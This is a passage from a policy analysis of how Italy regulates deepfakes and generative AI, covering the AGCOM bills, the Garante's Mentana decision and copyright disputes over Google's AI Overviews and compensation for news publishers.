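Bill 2580, *Introduzione dell’articolo 171-ter.1 della legge 22 aprile 1941, n. 633* (Carfagna, Brambilla and colleagues, 2025), relies heavily on identifying users. It would require platforms to check an identity document or digital identity when someone registers. Users who posted unmarked deepfakes would risk a fine of €250 to €500. Carfagna and colleagues also promise a new criminal offence in the bill's introduction, but none of the bill's seven articles creates one.

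The most detailed case for involving AGCOM is in Bill 2927, *Disposizioni per la tutela dell’identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini*. Ascani, Schlein and colleagues (2026) argue there that the DSA requires platforms to act promptly but sets no precise deadline for removal. The Garante has an urgent 48-hour procedure, but only for sexually explicit material, so a victim of a non-sexual deepfake has no equivalent administrative route. This is a fair description of the gap, although victims can ask a civil court for an urgent order.

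None of the three had become law by December 2026. Bill 2212 went furthest, but on 18 February 2026 the Chamber's constitutional affairs committee voted to report against it (Ascani, Braga and colleagues, 2026, *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni*). Besides the possible conflict with AgID and ACN, the committee objected that the bill overlapped with Article 24 of Law 132/2025, which required the government to create, by decree, tools for stopping the spread of illegal AI-generated content and removing it. Bills 2580 and 2927 do not appear to have reached a vote.

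### What the Mentana case means for satire

The Garante has had to decide when a satirical deepfake on television becomes misleading. The programme *Striscia la Notizia*, on Mediaset's Canale 5, took real footage of Enrico Mentana, news director of the rival channel La7, in his own studio and dubbed it with an AI-generated version of his voice reading lines by the show's writers. Mentana complained that many viewers believed the clips and insulted him because of them.

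The broadcaster, RTI, argued that it had licensed the footage from La7 and was exercising its right to satire. It pointed to disclaimers in the programme and online, and noted that the AI Act's disclosure duty did not yet apply. Mentana replied that permission to use footage does not include permission to alter what a person says in it.

The Garante's decision, number 577 of 23 July 2026, was published on 7 August. The Garante accepted that the clips were satire and that RTI did not need Mentana's consent. But it found that the setting was real, the alteration was hard to notice and the statements were not exaggerated enough to reveal the joke. It also found the disclaimers too weak for an average or inattentive viewer, or for someone who tuned in late. PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026) describes this reasoning in detail.

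The Garante found breaches of the rules on fairness, transparency and data protection by design in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It banned RTI from using Mentana's data in this way again and issued a formal warning. It did not impose a fine, because the legal question was new. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority* reports the same findings and measures.

The case shows that a regulator can use data protection law against a broadcast deepfake without any AI labelling power. The decision came almost sixteen months after the Garante first asked RTI for information in March 2025, and followed written defences and a hearing. Under bill 2212 or 2927, AGCOM could have to make a similar judgement about a political video in a day or so, without hearing from the person who posted it.

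### Should AGCOM be able to order fast removal?

The best argument for the bills is that a fake released on the last weekend of a campaign can do its damage before a prosecutor has questioned anyone. Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto, l’Italia ha un’opportunità di leadership europea* makes this point and proposes 24-hour removal orders from AGCOM, limited to content made to deceive voters. Satire and declared parody would be exempt.

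But speed makes mistakes more likely, and an election leaves little time to correct them. If AGCOM removes a genuine recording of a candidate, a successful appeal the following week won't help voters. Politicians would have a reason to call embarrassing footage fake. Platforms might also remove lawful material as soon as a request arrived, to avoid a dispute with the regulator. AGCOM's anti-piracy system, which also uses a 30-minute limit, blocked access to Google Drive by mistake in October 2024.

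The protection for satire in bill 2212 is also uneven. It names broadcasters, streaming services and newspapers, but not private users who post jokes. Those users would have to rely on the definition of deceptive content, which mainly covers material that people could reasonably take to be authentic. The Roman arena video would probably fall outside that definition, but a dry, realistic imitation like the Mentana clips would be much harder to classify.

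EU law creates another problem. In 2023, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against the Austrian regulator, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general duties of this kind on platforms established elsewhere in the EU. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. An Italian order about one specific video would be easier to defend than a 24-hour deadline for every platform.

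A narrower power therefore seems more promising than any of the three bills. It could apply only during the campaign, to realistic footage of things a candidate did not say or do, and only at that candidate's request. AGCOM could order a prominent label, or removal only if a label would not work, and a judge would review the order within a day or two. This would still miss some fakes, but it would reduce the risk of AGCOM deciding which political jokes are acceptable.

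### A fake video two days before a vote

Suppose that on a Friday, two days before polls open, an anonymous user posts a realistic video in which a candidate appears to withdraw from the race. The candidate holds no public office. The video has no label, and the very large platform that hosts it is established in Ireland.

| Who | What they can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Remove, label or demote the video under its own rules or after a report | Possibly within hours, but the DSA sets no fixed deadline |
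| AGCOM | Alert the platform, the Irish coordinator and the Commission; act against Italian channels that repeat the fake | Same day for alerts; 48 hours under par condicio |
| Commission | Demand information, order the platform to keep data, or open a systemic-risk case | Days for the first steps; months or longer for a decision |
| ACN | Investigate a deployer that failed to disclose the deepfake, or a provider that failed to mark it | Almost certainly after the vote |
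| Garante | Restrict the use of the candidate's image and voice | Days in an urgent case; many months for a full decision |
| Prosecutor | Investigate and seek to have the video seized or blocked | Hours or days for an urgent measure; years for a trial |

The candidate's best first step is to report the video to the platform, with evidence that it is fake. A trusted flagger could give the report priority. A complaint to AGCOM under Article 53 of the DSA would be far too slow, because AGCOM has 60 days just to pass it to Ireland. AGCOM could call the platform on Friday, but it has no clear power to order the video's removal.

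The Commission would examine how the platform handles election risks in general, not rule on a single video. After the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, the Commission did not order TikTok to preserve data until 5 December. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote the next day. ACN would first need to know who made the video, because a campaign agency could be a deployer but a private user probably would not be.

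The Garante has stronger powers than AGCOM here, at least formally. It had already issued a general warning to people who use deepfake services, the *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2025). The Irish data protection authority would normally lead on a platform based in Ireland, but the GDPR lets other authorities take provisional measures in urgent cases. The Garante was working with its Irish counterpart on X's chatbot Grok in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* (2026).

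The candidate should also file a criminal complaint on Friday, since prosecutors would normally need one to pursue the deepfake offence. They could start investigating the election offence without it, because a false withdrawal might trick supporters into changing their vote. In an urgent case, a prosecutor can order a seizure and ask a judge to confirm it afterwards, although a foreign platform might not comply before Sunday.

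AGCOM could do much more if an Italian television channel repeated the video as genuine on Friday evening. It could order the channel to broadcast a correction, possibly before the polls opened.

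## Copyright and AI search answers, 2021–2026

AGCOM has much stronger powers over online copyright than over deepfakes. It can order internet providers to block a pirate site within 30 minutes, and it can calculate what a platform should pay a newspaper for using its articles. Neither power was designed for generative AI. Site blocking is almost useless against AI-generated content, but the fair compensation rules might apply to the answers that search engines now generate from news articles. When Italian publishers complained about those answers in Google Search, they relied on the Digital Services Act, and AGCOM had to send the matter to the European Commission.

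### Blocking pirate sites

AGCOM adopted its online copyright regulation in December 2013. A rightholder files a complaint that identifies the work and the pages where it appears. AGCOM can then order the removal of the work from a server in Italy or, if the site is hosted abroad, order Italian internet providers to block access. AGCOM does not need a court's approval first, but the recipient can challenge the order in the administrative courts.

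AGCOM's earlier procedure was too slow to block illegal streams of a football match while it was being played. Law 93 of 14 July 2023 let AGCOM order urgent blocks without first hearing the other side, and extend them to future addresses that lead to the same content. AGCOM worked out the technical requirements with the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, at meetings that began in September 2023, according to AGCOM's *Legge contro la pirateria online* (2023). The resulting system, Piracy Shield, started in February 2024. Accredited rightholders enter the addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers have 30 minutes to block them. AGCOM later extended the fast procedure beyond live sport to content such as film premieres.

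The system's main weakness is that many lawful services can share one internet address with a pirate stream, so a hasty report can cut off sites that have nothing to do with piracy.

### Fair compensation for news publishers

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit the use of their publications by online services. Italy implemented it in 2021 through Article 43-bis of its copyright law and added a negotiating procedure that is not in the directive. AGCOM set the criteria for payment in resolution 3/23/CONS of January 2023.

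1. The publisher and the platform negotiate. The platform must supply the data needed to value the articles and must not make the publisher's content less visible in search results during the talks.
2. If they have not agreed after 30 days, either side can ask AGCOM to determine the amount.
3. AGCOM has 60 days. It starts from the platform's advertising revenue from the articles and subtracts what the publisher earns from visitors the platform sends it. The publisher can receive up to 70% of the remainder, depending on factors such as its readership and the number of journalists it employs.
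4. If the two sides still do not sign a contract, either can go to court.

Di Giorgi (2026) points out in *Meta v. AGCOM* that AGCOM's price does not bind the parties, though it gives them a benchmark. AGCOM can fine a platform up to 1% of its annual turnover for withholding data, but not for rejecting the price.

Links and "very short extracts" of articles are free to use. Italian law defines an extract as very short if it does not remove the need to read the whole article. This definition dates from 2021, before Google added AI summaries to its search results, but it could matter a great deal for those summaries.

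Meta challenged resolution 3/23/CONS before the Lazio regional administrative court. It argued that the system risked becoming a kind of news tax, according to *Should Facebook pay newspapers?* by the law firm Canella Camaiora. The Lazio court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance, and the Court ruled on 12 May 2026 in Case C-797/23.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted every main element of the Italian system: the duties to negotiate, keep content visible and supply data, and AGCOM's powers to set criteria, determine an amount and impose fines. The Court reasoned that publishers are in a weaker bargaining position because only the platforms know how much they earn from news.

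*CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment* (2026), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), sets out the conditions of the approval. Publishers must still be able to refuse permission or give it for free. Platforms cannot be required to pay for articles they do not use, and the duties and fines must be proportionate. The Lazio court has to check whether Italian law meets these conditions.

Di Giorgi, of AGCOM, calls the judgment an important endorsement of the Italian model. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati (2026) was more cautious in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, because she thought it unclear whether a platform "uses" an article that one of its users has posted. This uncertainty is a serious problem for claims against Facebook, where users share much of the news. If the Lazio court decides that Meta does not use those articles,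 Meta will owe nothing for them.

### What Article 25 of the AI law changed

Article 25 of Law 132/2025 amended the copyright law to specify that protected works must be human creations, and that works made with the help of AI qualify if they result from the author's intellectual work. A novelist who uses a chatbot to tidy up a draft therefore keeps the copyright, while someone who types a single prompt for an image probably gets none. The article does not say how much human work is enough or how an author should prove it, so courts will have to decide case by case.

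It also added Article 70-septies, on text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of works). AI developers may mine works they can lawfully access if they follow two existing articles. Article 70-ter allows mining for scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions. Article 70-quater allows mining by everyone else, including companies, unless the rightholder has opted out. The new provision mostly confirms that the 2021 rules apply to AI, including generative AI. Article 26 of the same law adds a small criminal fine for mining that breaks those rules.

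Article 25 does not define a valid opt-out. A newspaper might express its opt-out in its terms of use, in a file that crawlers read, or in both. In *Delibera n. 127/26/CONS* (2026), AGCOM notes that the Commission is studying a central EU register of opt-outs.

It is also uncertain whether the EU exception for text and data mining covers the training of generative models. That question was before the Court of Justice in May 2026, and national courts had reached different conclusions. In GEMA v. OpenAI, for example, a Munich court held that training can involve reproducing works, because the models had memorised protected texts and repeated them in their output. If the Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly, Italian courts will have to read Article 70-septies the same way.

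Article 25 gives AGCOM no task, and Article 16 of the law requires the government to assign disputes over training data to the specialised business courts. According to Assosoftware's *Audizione Lasorella Comm. riunite Trasporti e Attivita produttive 06.05* (2025), Lasorella had found the bill's approach to training interesting but thought copyright still needed a compromise.

### Could AGCOM use its copyright powers on AI?

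Site blocking works when an illegal copy is at a known address. An AI developer, however, trains a model on its own servers, often outside Italy, and may have deleted the copies it used before anyone complains. AGCOM could block a pirate library where a developer got its books, but the model trained on them would still work.

AI answers are also hard to block individually because the system generates a new one for each user. AGCOM would have to block the whole chatbot or search engine, and a court would almost certainly find that disproportionate.

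Fair compensation fits AI search answers better. Google selects the articles and composes the text, so Rosati's doubt about content posted by users applies less. The Italian definition of a very short extract also helps publishers, since a good summary may well remove the need to read the article. But copyright does not protect facts, so Google could argue that an answer reporting the news in entirely new words does not reproduce the publication. A publisher could reply that Google had to copy the article to produce the answer. AGCOM does not appear to have ruled on such a claim.

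Article 43-bis is harder to apply to AI training. The text and data mining exception also covers the press publishers' right, so a publisher that has not opted out may have no claim to payment. A publisher that has opted out can refuse permission or set a price. But AGCOM's formula starts from the advertising revenue linked to particular articles, and it is hard to see how AGCOM would calculate that for a model trained on a large part of the web.

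Rosati draws a broader conclusion from the judgment, arguing that proposals to let developers train without consent in return for a payment have no legal foundation, because an exclusive right includes the right to refuse. Her argument is convincing as a limit on what Italy can do alone, but the EU could still change the directive.

### The complaint about Google's AI answers

Google introduced AI Overviews in Italy in March 2025. The feature places a generated summary, with links to some of its sources, above the ordinary search results. AI Mode, a conversational version, followed.

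FIEG, the federation of Italian newspaper publishers, complained to AGCOM about Google's AI Overviews on 16 October 2025. It wanted the European Commission to open a case under the Digital Services Act, and publishers were taking similar action in other EU countries, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) records the arguments on both sides. FIEG argued that a search engine should send readers to the sites that produce the news, not replace them. Publishers lose advertising revenue when they lose visits, and small independent publishers depend most on search traffic. FIEG added that AI summaries can contain errors that readers cannot easily check, and that Google does not make clear how it selects sources. Publishers had no practical way to refuse, because keeping their articles out of the summaries could also remove them from ordinary search results.

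AGCOM sent Google a list of questions in November. Google replied in January 2026, denying that AGCOM had the power to ask them but answering anyway. It described both features as parts of Google Search that rely on its existing ranking systems. It added that the summaries do not appear for every search and that their links help users find sites they would otherwise have missed. Google had also started a pilot programme of commercial partnerships with news publishers in December 2025. Its head of government affairs in Italy, Diego Ciulli, said he did not believe the features would stop people reading newspapers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Google's Ai and the use of newspaper content*.

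AGCOM held hearings with Google, FIEG and FISC, the federation of Catholic weeklies. It concluded from the two federations' data that AI summaries make users significantly less likely to visit the original source. This is plausible, but the data came from the complainants and the resolution gives no figures. The general state of the press is weak evidence either way. AGCOM told Parliament in July 2026 that daily print sales fell by 9.3% in 2025, but sales had been falling since long before AI Overviews existed.

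### Why AGCOM referred the case

AGCOM could not decide the complaint itself because the provider of Google Search is in Ireland and only the Commission enforces the systemic-risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Under Article 65(2), a national coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a matter if it suspects a breach of those duties, or a systematic breach of any other DSA rule that seriously affects users in its country.

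AGCOM's Council approved the request on 29 April 2026. Commissioner Giomi voted against it, according to GizChina's *AGCOM vs Google, the clash over the use of AI in search*. The German coordinator had already sent a similar request. AGCOM found that Google's answers had not fully removed the concerns about pluralism, but it did not find that Google had broken the law.

The systemic-risk argument seems the stronger part of the request. AI Overviews appear in ordinary search without users choosing them, and AGCOM feared that small publishers and minority views could drop out of the answers. The request also cites Article 27, on the transparency of recommender systems. That article refers to online platforms, which the DSA treats separately from search engines, so Google could dispute whether it applies.

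FIEG had also complained that Google used articles without paying for them. The DSA has no mechanism for setting compensation, so even a successful case might change how Google displays its answers without earning publishers anything.

A German media regulator acted more directly, declaring that national media law applied to AI Overviews. It argued that the summaries push links to other media out of view and fall outside the DSA's liability exemption, Euronext reported. Google planned to appeal.

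### What the Commission has done since

The Commission does not appear to have opened a DSA investigation into the two features by early December 2026, and Article 65 sets no deadline for it to respond to AGCOM.

The European Commission has been more active under competition law. On 9 December 2025, months before AGCOM's request, it began investigating whether Google had imposed unfair terms on publishers and other content creators or given its own AI an advantage over rivals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit by EU Abuse of Dominance Probe Over AI Tools* (2025).

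In June 2026, Google announced an opt-out that would let publishers withdraw from AI search without affecting their ranking. In July, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use it, as The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports. If it works as described, the opt-out would meet FIEG's objection about the forced choice. But if a newspaper withdraws, the summary may cite a competitor instead, so many publishers might not dare to use the opt-out.

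Google launched the features in France in July, and five French publishing and digital-media groups announced a further complaint on 29 October. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that fines in the competition case can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission has also ordered changes to Google Search under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market conduct of the largest platforms. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this decision does not cover AI Overviews.

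The competition case might get publishers better terms, but it does not replace the assessment AGCOM asked for. Google could sign licences with the largest newspapers and still leave local ones out of its answers.

### Talks between publishers and platforms

AGCOM set up a technical roundtable on 27 May 2026, through resolution 127/26/CONS. Google, FIEG and FISC had already asked to take part. AGCOM also invited social networks, other search engines, press publishers and media trade associations. The invitation does not specifically mention companies that offer only a chatbot, but it is broad enough to include them.

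The table has four subjects:

- platforms' use of copyrighted journalism in AI systems, including transparency and fair payment
- opt-outs from text and data mining
- how platforms select news, and the effect on pluralism
- ways to prevent and detect disinformation that involves AI.

The head of AGCOM's digital services directorate coordinates the work, and the Council receives an update at least every six months. AGCOM's *Allegato A alla delibera n. 127/26/CONS* (2026) allows participants to draw up good practice and forms of self-regulation and to send proposals to the Council, but they cannot issue binding rules. AGCOM reserved the right to adopt its own measures in light of the talks, but the resolution gives it no new powers over platforms.

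The first meeting was due on 15 July. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, AGCOM described the talks the day before as voluntary and acknowledged that most of the issues fell under European jurisdiction. Google may prefer a voluntary arrangement to an order from Brussels, but it has little reason to commit itself in Italy while the Commission is still examining its opt-out.

AGCOM does not appear to have published any results by early December. The first update to the Council was due by late November, counting from the resolution, but AGCOM does not have to publish it. Three months of talks had evidently not settled the matter for FIEG, book publishers and broadcasters. They jointly called for fair competition and copyright protection in Rome on 22 October, as Spot and Web's *Editori, radio e TV fanno fronte comune* (2026) reported.
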